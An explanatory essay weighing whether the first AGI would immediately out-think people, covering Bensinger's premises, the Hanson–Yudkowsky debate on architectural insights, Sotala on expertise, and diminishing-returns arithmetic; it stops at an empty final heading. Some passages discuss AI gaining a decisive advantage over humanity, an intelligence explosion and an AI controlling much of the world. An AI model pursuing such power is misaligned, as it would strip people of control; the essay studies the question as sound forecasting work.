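# Would the first AGI out-think people by default? Limits of human cognition and diminishing returns to better mental architectures

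## The two claims and what they would mean

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means a machine that can do essentially all intellectual work at the level of a capable human professional. People who study AI disagree about how capable the first one would be. A biologist, for example, reads the literature, chooses a question, designs and runs experiments, and invents a new way to measure something when the old one fails. *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes a "virtual biologist" that does all of this, giving instructions to laboratory robots or to people. The first machine that can do the whole job might be roughly equivalent to one more biologist, or it might already be far better than any biologist alive.

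One answer is that the first AGI would think far better than people immediately, or very soon after. Rob Bensinger gives this answer in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The argument is that human thinking is slow, holds few items in mind at once and makes frequent errors, and a machine able to do human-level science would lack at least some of these limits from the start. Nobody would have to set out to build a superhuman mind. The machine's abilities would pass human level as they improved, and it would be a coincidence if they stopped there.

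The opposing claim is that how a mind is organised matters little compared with what it knows and how much computing power it has. The economist Robin Hanson argued this in *Debating Yudkowsky*, a 2011 post on the blog Overcoming Bias. If each improvement in organisation adds less than the one before, no clever design will carry an early system far past the people who built it. The forum question *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be “Easy”?* makes a broader claim. It predicts steeply diminishing returns on every kind of investment in thinking, including computing and labour, around and beyond the best human ability.

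Both claims can be true. Hanson was debating Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, about whether one team could race ahead of the rest of the world. He set aside the advantages of silicon over brains because every competing team would have them. Those advantages are a large part of what Bensinger has in mind. A machine with an ordinary design might out-think people just by running faster. So evidence that better designs add little weakens the first claim only to the extent that the claim relies on the machine having a better design.

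### Terms

An AGI, in the sense used here, could do competent work in fields as different as tax accounting and structural engineering. To out-think people is to reach better conclusions than capable people do, or equally good ones sooner, across most intellectual work. A doctor out-thinks her colleagues on a single case if she finds a diagnosis they missed, or finds it days before they do. A pocket calculator doesn't out-think people in this sense, because it is only faster at arithmetic, which is a small part of intellectual work.

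Cost also complicates comparisons, because a model can outscore people while costing far more than they would. *Superhuman Isn't Well Specified* gives the example of o3, an OpenAI model that scored 87.5% on a test where the average paid online worker got about 64%. To reach that score, o3 wrote as much text as 5,700 copies of *War and Peace*, at a price above most people's annual salary.

"By default" means without any effort or breakthrough beyond what made the system an AGI. For example, someone who trades a bicycle for a car travels faster by default, but would need more than the car to win a rally.

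The architecture of a mind or an AI model is its parts, their connections, its memory and its method of learning. Its scale is the amount of computation, data and parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and its content is the knowledge and skill it has acquired. In a restaurant kitchen, the architecture would be the arrangement of the stations, who passes what to whom, where the orders hang and how a new cook learns the work; the scale would be the number of cooks and stoves; and the content would be the recipes and knife skills the cooks have learned. Hardware is separate from all three, like the heat of the ovens. These categories overlap somewhat, since a better method of learning also leaves a system with more content.

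### Which machine counts as the first AGI

The answer depends largely on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Bensinger uses the phrase "STEM-level AGI" (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) for a single general reasoner with the mental machinery that the hard sciences need. Such a system might still know no physics, for the same reason that many clever people cannot solve physics problems. One ability he expects only such a system to have is matching smart human performance across all the scientific work that people do in one hard science. A machine could meet that standard and be only as good as one smart scientist, so the claim that it would be far better needs an argument.

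*Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), from AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, defines "superhuman AI" differently, as a set of systems that together reach human level on virtually all tasks and go well beyond it on some. The systems can divide the work, so none of them needs to be a general reasoner. No individual human reaches human level on all tasks in this sense, because that would mean doing every job as well as the person who is best at it. Only the human population as a whole does that. This standard makes the first claim close to true by definition.

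Katja Grace (2015), in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*, explains why something similar happens even to definitions that leave out the word "superhuman". If a machine's skills develop at different rates, the others will have long passed human level by the time the slowest reaches it. She pointed out that a "human-level" AI built in 2015 would have been much better than people at arithmetic. *When human level is the wrong threshold for AI* applies the same reasoning to systems that have not yet reached human level, which will be better than people at some things and worse at others. The first claim therefore has an easy version and a hard one. In the easy version, the first AGI beats people at many things, which is nearly certain if Grace is right. In the hard version, the only one worth disputing, it beats them at most intellectual work, including the skills that took AI longest to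 acquire.

Other authors set the bar lower or higher. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that AGI generally means a system that handles increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, says in its overview *AGI* that the term is commonly defined as a system that matches or exceeds people on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI", which he defines as smarter than a Nobel laureate across most relevant fields and working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Such a system would out-think people by definition.

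Whether a machine counts as human-level also depends on its price. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) distinguishes a machine that reproduces human work at any cost from one that does so at a human wage. Grace thought the first kind could plausibly come years before the second. An AGI that costs ten billion dollars a year to run, and perhaps runs slower than a person, would be unlikely to out-think anybody in practice, whatever it can do in principle.

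In the autumn of 2026, people disagree about whether AGI already exists. After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September, Jensen Huang of the chip maker NVIDIA declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold. George Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term's meaning has shifted since it left the technical literature. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind still puts AGI two or three years off, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He has listed learning that continues after training and better memory among the missing pieces, and both are matters of architecture. Researchers can already test how well the first AGI thinks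 if Huang is right, but they can only test its predecessors if Hassabis is right.

### Three curves

People use "diminishing returns to intelligence" to mean at least three different things. They may mean that each improvement in architecture adds less intelligence than the last, that each extra unit of computation adds less intelligence, or that each extra unit of intelligence achieves less in the world, whether in cured diseases, finished bridges or profits.

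The curves can have different shapes. Altman thinks that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources spent on it, so his second curve flattens strongly. He also thinks that the social and economic value of each further step in intelligence is "super-exponential", so his third curve gets steeper and steeper. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, was more pessimistic about how computing turns into human benefit. He wrote in 2018 for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold over several decades, but human health and happiness plainly had not.

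Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence" also belong to the third curve. Just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, a laboratory waiting for cells to grow gains little from a cleverer biologist. He still expects high returns in some areas, and thinks more talented researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more.

The curves are easy to mix up, and Amodei himself moves from one to another. In a footnote included in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, he uses those same decreasing returns to explain why AI that builds better AI will have less effect than one might imagine. This follows if slow experiments and scarce data hold up AI research as they do biology, but it does not follow from the biology alone. A commenter there complains of finding no argument that progress would stop near the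 top of the human range.

The dispute over better mental architectures is chiefly about the first curve, which is also the hardest to draw. Nobody has a unit for an improvement in architecture; the best substitute is probably the amount of computation that a new design saves in reaching the same result. The second curve matters because AI systems have usually gained better architectures and more computation together, so the two effects have to be separated. The third matters because people judge intelligence by its effects. Noah Smith wrote in Noahpinion in 2026 that AGI "is certainly here" and yet the world remains much the same. A reader could conclude that the machines are less intelligent than they look, or that a shortage of intelligence was never the main constraint on change.

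### Diminishing returns in numbers

A small calculation makes the idea exact. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, estimate that a chess program gains about 242 points of Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, for each tenfold increase in computing power. If that held without limit, the rating would follow the formula

rating = starting rating + 242 × log₁₀(C),

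where C is computing power as a multiple of what the program had at the start.

| Computing power (C) | Points above the start | Points per extra unit of computing in this step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | |
| 10 | 242 | 27 |
| 100 | 484 | 2.7 |
| 1,000 | 726 | 0.27 |

Every row adds the same 242 points and takes ten times as much computing power as the row before. Returns diminish, but there is no ceiling, because enough computing power would reach any rating. Progress can even look steady over time. Thompson and colleagues find that the computing power behind chess programs grew by 38% a year, or about tenfold every seven years, which would add a roughly constant number of points each year.

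A ceiling is a different thing, and chess has one. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten imagines a player who errs on 1% of moves in games of fifty moves a side. She plays about half her games without a mistake. Against a perfect opponent, she draws those games and at worst loses the rest, so she scores at least a quarter of the points. That places her no more than about 200 Elo points below perfect play, and more computing could not raise her rating further than that. Noughts and crosses has a ceiling near human ability, but nobody has shown that science does.

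The shape of a curve also depends on the unit used to measure output. In Elo, expected results depend on the difference between two players' ratings. A player rated 100 points higher is expected to score 64% of the available game points, and one rated 242 points higher should score about four times as much as the opponent. Felten describes an equivalent scale, ExpElo, which makes the same predictions from the ratio between ratings. On such a scale, each tenfold increase in computing multiplies the rating by about four, giving the sequence 1, 4, 16, 65, whereas Elo rises in equal steps. Returns still diminish, because the rating grows less than tenfold, but they do so far more gently. Felten defends Elo as the natural choice because chess officials adopted it long before the argument about AI, and the US federation's skill classes are evenly spaced on it. One of his readers, Sami Liedes, objected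 that we really have only a ranking of players, so any number attached to it is arbitrary. Felten granted that this was arguably correct for chess and pointed to fields with a clearer natural measure, such as the share of images a program gets wrong.

Even an error rate can mislead, though. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task made of many steps, where one slip ruins the whole. If p is the chance of getting a single step right, and s is the chance of success one demands on the whole task, the longest task a system can manage has about

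H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. Set s at one half. A system that is right 90% of the time per step then manages about 7 steps, one at 99% manages 69, and one at 99.9% manages 693. The first improvement was worth nine percentage points and the second less than one, a textbook case of diminishing returns, while the length of the task grew tenfold both times. The formula assumes that every step is equally risky and that the system never catches its own mistakes, and Sinha and colleagues offer it as an illustration under those assumptions.

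In a reply to the forum question *Why do People Think Intelligence Will be “Easy”?*, a commenter applies the same arithmetic to the second claim. A sceptic had asked why, if returns must diminish at some point, anyone should be confident that the point lies far beyond the peak of human intelligence. The commenter answers that going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy lets one plan ten times further ahead, so by that measure returns do not diminish at all. For a scientist's work, the length of a job finished correctly is surely a better measure than marks on a short test. But the answer assumes the gain in accuracy, so it leaves open where returns start to flatten. If they flatten only far above the level of the best human scientist, diminishing returns give no reason to expect early AGI to stay close to us.

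What an AGI might become after redesigning itself a few times is a related but separate question. The answer depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. If a machine's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to itself, it grows exponentially. In Felten's alternative, the rate is proportional only to the logarithm of intelligence, so intelligence after time T grows like T log T, barely faster than linearly. David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that predictions of runaway self-improvement rest on growth assumptions that their defenders have not supported. Even if he is right, the first AGI could still out-think people as soon as it is built.

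### What different evidence can show

Engineering estimates of thinking speed can put bounds on how much sooner a machine might reach a conclusion, but they don't measure whether the conclusion is good. Laboratory tests of memory and error can show how tight human limits are and whether current models share them, but only on tasks simple enough for an experimenter to control.

Comparing brains provides evidence about the first curve. Architecture matters a good deal if cleverer species or people have differently organised brains, and less if they mostly have more of the same. Controlled comparisons of machine architectures are the most direct evidence, because researchers can change the design while holding computation and data fixed. However, the expense mostly limits these comparisons to small models.

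Records comparing AI systems with people can show how long machines stayed near human level on a given task before passing it, but they don't separate the effects of architecture, scale and content. Expert surveys show what informed people expect, and are about as reliable as those people's past forecasts.

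## Theory: why the first AGI might out-think people from the start

Bensinger expects the first AGI to surpass people immediately or very soon afterward. Most of his reasons concern how poorly the human brain suits scientific work, and the rest concern what engineers and computers could do better.

### Bensinger's premises

In the MIRI essay, Bensinger starts from the claim that people are nowhere near a cognitive ceiling. His evidence is that even narrow AI systems often surpass the whole human range at their task. Within a year, for example, programs for the board game Go went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest. Bensinger calls the example unrepresentative, but thinks it would be odd if scientific reasoning were an exception. People are close to the ceiling at some tasks. AI Impacts mentions choosing lunch from a menu and recording a phone number, which a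 machine could do faster or more cheaply but hardly better. Science probably has more in common with Go, since many of its problems are still open.

An AGI could also out-think people by being less biased. Bensinger thinks human science is visibly a mess, full of blind spots and motivated reasoning, and he points to technically simple advances that took scientists and mathematicians decades. The delays are real, though some advances look simple only because somebody has since explained them well. The first AGI might not be less biased, however, because a machine that learned to reason from human writing might pick up some human biases.

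The third premise concerns mental arithmetic and working memory, the information a mind can hold and manipulate at one time. People struggle to multiply even fairly small numbers in their heads. A different kind of reasoner could in principle hold thousands of complex mathematical structures in mind and work on them all at once. Mathematicians can use paper and computers, but Bensinger suggests that some insights might only occur to a mind that sees the connections between hundreds of structures directly. He may be right, but the idea is untested because no such mind has been available to study.

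His fourth premise is that natural selection never acted on scientific ability, beyond simple traits such as telling four objects from five. Science and writing are very recent by evolutionary standards. People do astrophysics with brains that evolved for other problems, so a mind designed for science should do better, just as a purpose-made tool should open a tin of paint better than a screwdriver does.

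The remaining premises are about machines. Engineers can train a system directly for mathematics and engineering, using tools that evolution lacked. A footnote adds the condition that they are trying to achieve great cognitive ability. This condition is easy to meet, since developers already train their models hard on mathematics and programming. Software also improves with more computing power, whereas nobody can add neurons to a scientist's brain. Finding a capable system takes developers far more computing power than running it, so whoever builds the first AGI should have plenty to run it with.

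The premises about people give good reason to think that performance far above human level is possible in science. They don't establish that the first machine to reach human level would already be well above it. Pigeons are far from the physical limits of flight, but the first aeroplane was slower than a pigeon. The claim that the first AGI would start well above human level therefore depends on the premises about machines.

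### Many ways to be ahead

Bensinger also argues that AI developers are unlikely to build an AGI that merely matches human scientists by accident, because it could pull ahead in many ways. Its possible advantages include speed, mathematical ability, growth with added hardware and skill at designing hardware, and he thinks that many of these would each be enough on their own. To stay level with human scientists, a machine would have to lack every one of those advantages for long enough for society to adjust.

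He doesn't think this kind of argument settles a question by itself. Discussing a similar argument about AI catastrophe, he notes that NASA's rocket launches usually succeed, even though many things have to go right at once. But NASA's engineers work to make every part succeed, whereas an AGI that stayed level with people would probably do so without anyone aiming for it.

Bensinger puts a number on "very soon" in a follow-up, *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, where he counts an AGI as early if somebody builds it within five years of the technology's invention. He dates the invention from when a developer correctly recognises that it could build a working system within a year. His wider argument can therefore hold even if the first AGI is only as good as a human scientist, provided that its successors improve quickly. The claim that the first AGI would itself out-think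 people is stronger. He also says in the follow-up that MIRI has never written a definitive case for expecting such systems to be very powerful.

Some well-known opponents of this view accept part of it. As Bensinger understands him, Paul Christiano, an AI researcher associated with forecasts of gradual progress, also expects little time between machines that match human scientists and machines that far surpass them. On Bensinger's account, Christiano mainly expected a longer wait before machines match human scientists.

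### Longer lists of advantages

The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists ten advantages of digital minds in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He reasons that the small changes in brain volume and wiring that separate people from other apes had enormous consequences, and that computers allow far larger changes. A machine's components and signals are much faster than a brain's, and a supercomputer can fill a warehouse, while a brain has to fit inside a skull. Machines also have more reliable parts and don't tire after hours or decline after decades. Engineers can edit and copy digital minds, and can move information from one to another.

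Luke Muehlhauser's list in *Plenty of Room Above Us*, part of Facing the Intelligence Explosion, also includes serial depth. The brain cannot rapidly perform a calculation that needs more than about a hundred sequential steps, so it relies heavily on parallel processing. A computer can run long sequences quickly and also work in parallel. Muehlhauser also quotes the novelist Vernor Vinge, who thought computers would be as smart as people, "but only briefly".

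Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, make a similar case in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online companion to their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe minds that think thousands of times faster than people, never sleep, copy themselves and share experiences, all before any improvement in the quality of their thought. Copying may matter most in practice. A company that trains one capable model can run as many copies as its hardware allows, while a hospital has to spend fifteen years training each new surgeon.

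Some of the advantages on these lists now look more likely than others. Muehlhauser included rationality because engineers could build machines around approximations of ideal Bayesian reasoning, the mathematically correct way to revise beliefs given evidence. Today's language models instead learn mostly from text that people wrote, and nothing guarantees that they reason correctly. Copying and freedom from fatigue are more likely advantages, because almost any software has them.

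*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also claims that strong superiority on one or two dimensions may be enough for a decisive advantage, and cites the Spanish conquistadors, whose brains were much like those of the people they conquered. That claim is about power in the world, and according to the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objected to a similar step in Bostrom's book because a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. He could be right even if the first AGI does out-think everybody.

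### What a machine could improve in an expert

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala starts from research on human experts to try to explain how a bigger memory or a faster processor would produce better judgement. He divides expertise into a store of learned patterns, which let an expert see at a glance what matters in a situation, and mental simulation, which the expert uses to work out what will happen when the situation is unfamiliar.

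One of his examples is a fire lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on what seemed to be an ordinary kitchen fire. The water did little, the room was too hot and the fire was strangely quiet. The lieutenant felt that something was wrong because the fire didn't match his stored patterns for kitchen fires. He ordered everyone out just before the floor collapsed into a burning basement that he hadn't known about. With more time, he might have mentally simulated a fire that started below and seen that it explained all three oddities.

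Sotala sees the clearest room for a machine to outdo people in simulation. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve only about three causes and six steps, and suspected that working memory sets the limit. In one of Klein's cases, an economics professor used just inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange to predict fairly accurately how Poland would fare as it moved from socialism to a market economy. He missed the government's reluctance to close unproductive factories. A machine with an explicit model could add that as a fourth factor and rerun the simulation, and computer models can already handle thousands of variables. But Sotala warns that combining very different models into one simulation would probably take far more memory and computing power.

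Even modest cognitive improvements might bring large gains. In a large forecasting tournament, the best participants predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. Sotala doubts that the best forecasters considered vastly more factors than the others. Forecasters also did better in teams, even though each member had to read much of the same material and could share it only as fast as they could write. A machine could pursue several lines of enquiry at once and pool the results immediately. The tournament gives Sotala's argument some support, but the best forecasters probably differed from the rest in several ways, so we can't attribute their success to better simulation alone.

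Patterns are harder to learn because they take practice with good feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters get that feedback and become reliable, but clinical psychologists and court judges often don't, and may be little better than beginners even after decades of experience. A machine could get some feedback from records, as chess players do when they study old games by guessing a grandmaster's next move and then looking it up. Sotala thinks this method would suit mathematics and software security, but physics would probably need new experiments.

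He also points out that adding memory chips to a simulated brain would not enlarge its working memory, which may depend on how well the brain separates relevant from irrelevant information. A larger working memory may therefore require a better architecture, and Bensinger's third premise doesn't follow just from computers' ability to store a lot.

The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence has argued that uncertainty builds up so fast in any forecast that extra intelligence eventually stops helping. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think people are near them. The size of the birth canal and the brain's energy needs helped to limit human intelligence, and it would be a strange coincidence if greater intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the same point. He still concludes only that there is a reasonable chance that AI could come to substantially outperform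 people in many fields.

### The uneven profile

Grace points out that by the time the last of a machine's skills reaches human level, the others will have passed it. So a machine could be merely human-level across the board only if all its abilities reached that level at the same time.

How far ahead the machine is as a whole depends on how its abilities combine. As an illustration with invented numbers, take a system with four abilities at 20, 10, 2 and 1 times human level. The first might be recall and the last scientific judgement. If strong abilities can make up for weak ones, a reasonable summary is the geometric mean:

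(20 × 10 × 2 × 1)^(1/4) ≈ 4.5.

The system is then about four and a half times as capable as a person. If its weakest ability limits the whole, its overall capability is the minimum, 1, which is exactly human-level.

A third possibility, the harmonic mean, lies between them. It applies if a job has four equal parts, done one after another, and the numbers are speeds relative to a person's. A person needs 4 units of time and the machine needs 1/20 + 1/10 + 1/2 + 1 = 1.65, so the machine finishes about 2.4 times as fast. The table shows how each summary changes with the weakest ability while the other three stay the same.

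| Weakest ability | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.5 | 2 |

The geometric mean surely gives the machine too high a score. It puts the machine well ahead of people even when its judgement is a tenth as good as theirs, and the overall score would not drop to 1 until its judgement fell to one four-hundredth of human level. Computers have been far better than people at arithmetic for decades, but this has not made them scientists.

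Judging overall ability by the weakest ability is too harsh, because a scientist whose assistant does all the statistics instantly will get more done. But the weakest ability probably limits original research more than routine work. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* quotes Soares's example of somebody who gets 90% of the way to understanding how a molecular machine would work. That person doesn't get 90% of the benefit, because the machine won't work. Soares uses the example to argue that deeper thinking can bring sudden gains. It also suggests that an AGI's existing strengths would count for little in such work until its weakest ability caught up.

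Even if overall ability is measured by the weakest ability, the first AGI matches people only until that ability improves. In the table, doubling it doubles overall ability. The improvement could take a month or a decade, depending on why the ability lagged. The profiles of real models give some idea of which abilities lag.

### Would the advantages fail together?

Bensinger's argument from many advantages is strongest if the advantages are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that there are six, each with a 50% chance of being present in the first AGI. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1/2)⁶, or about 98%. If all six depend entirely on the same condition, such as spare computing power, the chance is only 50%.

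Several of these advantages do seem to depend on computing power. Sotala notes that it probably determines how much a machine could hold in mind, how many possibilities it could weigh together and how many examples it could practise on in parallel. Running faster or in more copies also takes computing power. Exact arithmetic and freedom from fatigue need very little, but they are weak advantages by themselves, since office computers have both and don't out-think people. Most of the stronger advantages could be missing together if the first AGI had too little computing power.

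Bensinger considers a version of this worry about his wider argument, that one unnoticed error might undermine many apparently separate lines of reasoning. He replies that the core of the case is simple enough to check. On computing power, he again answers that running a system takes much less of it than finding the system does.

An AGI might also need its advantages just to reach human level. A machine might match a biologist only because fast searching makes up for poor judgement, in which case its speed wouldn't also put it ahead. Proponents can answer that different jobs need different mixtures of abilities, so a machine that only just matches people at the job that suits it least will be ahead in most others. This is a good answer for intellectual work in general, but a weaker one for the hardest science.

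### Would they improve scientific judgement?

More speed and memory could just produce bad ideas faster. Soares himself says he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work from trained software engineers that he could not do with a million hours from six-year-olds. Judgement about which problem to work on may be especially hard to improve, because expertise grows slowly, if at all, when feedback is scarce, and a scientist can wait years to learn whether a choice was good.

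Proponents can reply that the definition of AGI already partly answers this objection. A system that matches smart people across all the work of a science has judgement as good as theirs, and so far better than a six-year-old's, before its extra speed and memory are counted. It could follow up twenty hypotheses where a person has time for two, and keep all the results in view when choosing the next experiment. That should lead to better conclusions wherever people go wrong for lack of time or memory. The benefit is less certain when they go wrong because nobody has thought of the right idea. Bensinger suggests that some ideas need a larger working memory, but this is still a conjecture.

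### Could the first AGI be too expensive?

The first AGI might run on the minimum hardware needed to match a human brain's processing power and memory, which would leave it little speed to spare. In a separate paper on digital minds, Sotala counts something as a hardware advantage only if it exceeds that minimum. Nobody knows how large the minimum is, and the estimates he cites for running a software copy of a human brain span a factor of ten million. AI Impacts also raises the possibility that, if one brain can hold only enough knowledge for one career, a machine that could follow any career would have to store much more and might cost more to run than a brain.

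The main reply is Bensinger's comparison of the computing power needed to find a system with the power needed to run it. Suppose that training takes three months and uses as much computing as one copy of the finished system would use in a thousand years. The same hardware could then run 4,000 copies at once. Developers could instead run fewer copies faster, as far as the work allows, or give each copy longer to think.

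However, the reply depends on the finished system being cheap to run, which was a safer assumption in 2023 than it is now. OpenAI's o3, for example, reached its best test score only by writing at enormous length and cost. An AGI that had to do the same for every hard question would be slow and scarce at first, however much computing power had gone into training it. Proponents could accept this and still expect it to pull ahead of people within Bensinger's five years, as developers found cheaper ways to run it.

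Sotala thinks the first AGI's progress past human level could be very fast if it mostly required larger simulations and more parallel lines of thought. Progress could be much slower if it required new ideas beyond those that brought the machine to human level.

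## Theory: why better architectures might add less and less

Sotala expected progress past human level to be slow if it required new ideas, so it matters how much one new idea about how a mind is organised can add. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, and again in person in 2011 at an event at the trading firm Jane Street. Hanson thought that such ideas usually add little, and afterwards he summarised his reasons on Overcoming Bias.

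### The 2011 debate

The motion concerned an intelligence explosion, in which machines that can design better machines improve very quickly. Yudkowsky argued that whoever started one would soon control a much larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists did. Hanson argued against him.

Hanson thinks the dispute depends on how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. He counts only insights into thinking in general that people couldn't adopt without restructuring their brains. If many large ones remain and a team builds an AI around one of them, the AI might find the next insight sooner than all the other teams together, rebuild itself, and repeat the process until it was fantastically good at thinking. It could go from knowing almost nothing to knowing more than the rest of the world in a few weeks. If the insights are small,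 each would give the AI only a slight lead.

Hanson lists six reasons that Yudkowsky gave for expecting powerful insights. Three concern brains: people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, humans completely dominate chimpanzees, and no chimpanzee can work as a scientist. Hanson answers the first two by saying that clever people may just have better brain chemistry and that humans may owe their dominance to culture. To the third, he answers that people of low IQ can't do top jobs either, though nobody has shown that their brains lack a special part.

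Yudkowsky also pointed to the many specific mistakes people make in reasoning. Hanson replied that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and the resources it uses, and that biases may not hurt people much in the choices they usually face. He expects cheaper computing to make future minds more reliable, but doesn't count that as an architectural insight. Even so, the first AGI could make fewer mistakes than people without having a better architecture.

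Yudkowsky saw the invention of science as a general improvement in thinking, since it brought progress in many fields at once. Hanson suspected that people had tried something similar many times before, in communities too small for it to work. Science also didn't change anyone's brain. Yudkowsky's last reason was that AGI researchers concentrated on architecture and shared little content. Hanson pointed out that they were a small group, and that most AI researchers spent their time collecting small insights.

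Most of these answers offer another explanation for the same facts, so they don't settle how powerful the undiscovered insights are. Hanson therefore adds five reasons to think that powerful ones are rare. According to research on innovation, most of the value comes from many small improvements, and widely useful innovations usually need many others to support them. James Watt's steam engine, for example, needed John Wilkinson's method of boring accurate cylinders. An insight that improved nearly all thinking would be about as widely useful as an innovation can be, so it would probably need many supporting innovations too.

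Hanson also argues from history that whatever first set humans apart didn't immediately let them support a larger population, but only made the population they could support grow faster. Farming and industry had the same effect. He infers that all three changes worked by spreading innovations further and faster, and that any improvement in the brain must have mainly served that purpose.

His other reasons come from AI research. Older researchers commonly held that new architectures were nearly always rearrangements of old ones. Doug Lenat wrote Eurisko, the program whose architecture Yudkowsky most respected, and concluded from it that the main obstacle was too little content, because a system that knows more learns faster. And most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computing power, or when engineers combined many small contributions, as IBM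 did in Watson, the program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The point about rearrangements is the weakest of the five, because rearranging old parts can produce a major advance, as it did when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane from gliders, propellers and a petrol engine.

Hanson argues that large insights are rare, which isn't quite the same as diminishing returns. Returns diminish if researchers also tend to find the largest insights first. That seems likely, because large improvements are easier to notice than small ones.

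Even so, Hanson thinks superintelligences will exist and will owe their abilities mainly to vast content and computing power. He also leaves the advantages of silicon out of the comparison, so the first AGI could out-think people even if he is right about everything in the debate.

A reader of Hanson's summary raised another difficulty. The first superior machine researcher might have 10 or 100 times as many insights a week as the best human researcher, and many small insights could add up to a large lead. Those numbers are guesses, but the size of each insight matters less when a system finds them much faster.

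### Yudkowsky's longer reply

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the question as one about investment. A machine uses its thinking to make better minds, and the question is how much more thinking each round of improvement yields. He borrows k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If k had been below 1, the reaction would have died away.

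Yudkowsky describes an "intelligence fizzle" for k below 1. In one version, an amount of work w returns only log(w). If the machine reinvests the gain, it gets log(w + log(w)), and so on. Starting with w = 1,000 and using natural logarithms, the results are 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915. Reinvestment adds almost nothing, and millions of copies of the great mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one. With k slightly above 1, progress resembles the growth of the world economy, a view Yudkowsky roughly attributes to Hanson. With k far above 1, there is an explosion, which Yudkowsky expects.

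One of his reasons is that evolution didn't seem to need exponentially more effort for each improvement in the brains of human ancestors. He also expects engineers to have an easier time than evolution because they can plan. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because the intermediate forms are hard to evolve, but an engineer can picture the finished wheel and work towards it.

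Yudkowsky adds that we know of no reason why better minds should become much harder to build just past the human level. This is his most relevant point for the first AGI, and it was a good one in 2013, but the way developers now build AI weakens it somewhat. A language model learns largely from human writing, which contains many examples of competent thinking but none of superhuman thinking, so progress might slow near human level. Developers can get around this where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics, but less easily where it takes years to tell a brilliant idea from a bad one.

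Hanson's explanation of human success by culture suggests that our ancestors made a large gain that nobody can make again. Yudkowsky accepts that humans may have crossed such thresholds, language among them, but doubts that every important one is behind us. He argues that machines could copy whole skills from one to another, so people may be only 1% of the way to full sharing of knowledge. He acknowledges that going from no sharing to 1% might matter far more than going from 1% to 99%, but asks why, in that case, printing seems to have done more for civilisation than writing or speech.

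He also explains how returns to architecture could rise with scale. An innovation that costs a million dollars and improves all of a company's processes by 1% is a terrible investment for a ten-million-dollar company but an excellent one for a billion-dollar company. Similarly, a slightly better design is worth more to a developer with a hundred thousand chips than to one with ten. If developers keep adding chips, each new design might therefore save a smaller percentage of their computing power than the last but still free up more in total.

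### Who was right about deep learning?

In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky expected AI to depend mostly on algorithms rather than on lots of hardware. During the debate with Hanson, he guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind about as clever as a person's. After 2012, however, AI came to depend on much more hardware. Researchers ran neural networks, a decades-old idea, on graphics chips that made much larger networks practical, and they have kept adding computing power ever since. Hanson, who had credited cheaper hardware and old methods for most successes, had much less reason to be surprised.

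Hanson did worse at predicting where the content would come from. He thought highly of Cyc, Lenat's later project, in which people entered facts about the world by hand, though by 2011 he acknowledged that it might have the wrong content or format. Language models learned far more from ordinary text, and they did so with fairly simple designs that work for many subjects, which Yudkowsky counts as evidence for his own view.

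They disagreed again in 2017 about AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed the best human Go players without training on any human games. Yudkowsky argued that discarding centuries of human knowledge had improved the program. Hanson thought it was weak evidence, because he had always allowed that a narrow tool might progress quickly without much content. The more general systems that followed have mostly supported his view, since developers train them on a large share of everything people have written.

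The record favours Hanson on hardware and content, but it is less clear on architecture because better designs and more hardware arrived together. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders argue that researchers could have made a lot of progress on 2008 computers with today's algorithms. Hanson's side can answer that nobody would have discovered those algorithms without powerful computers to try them on.

### Naam's calculation

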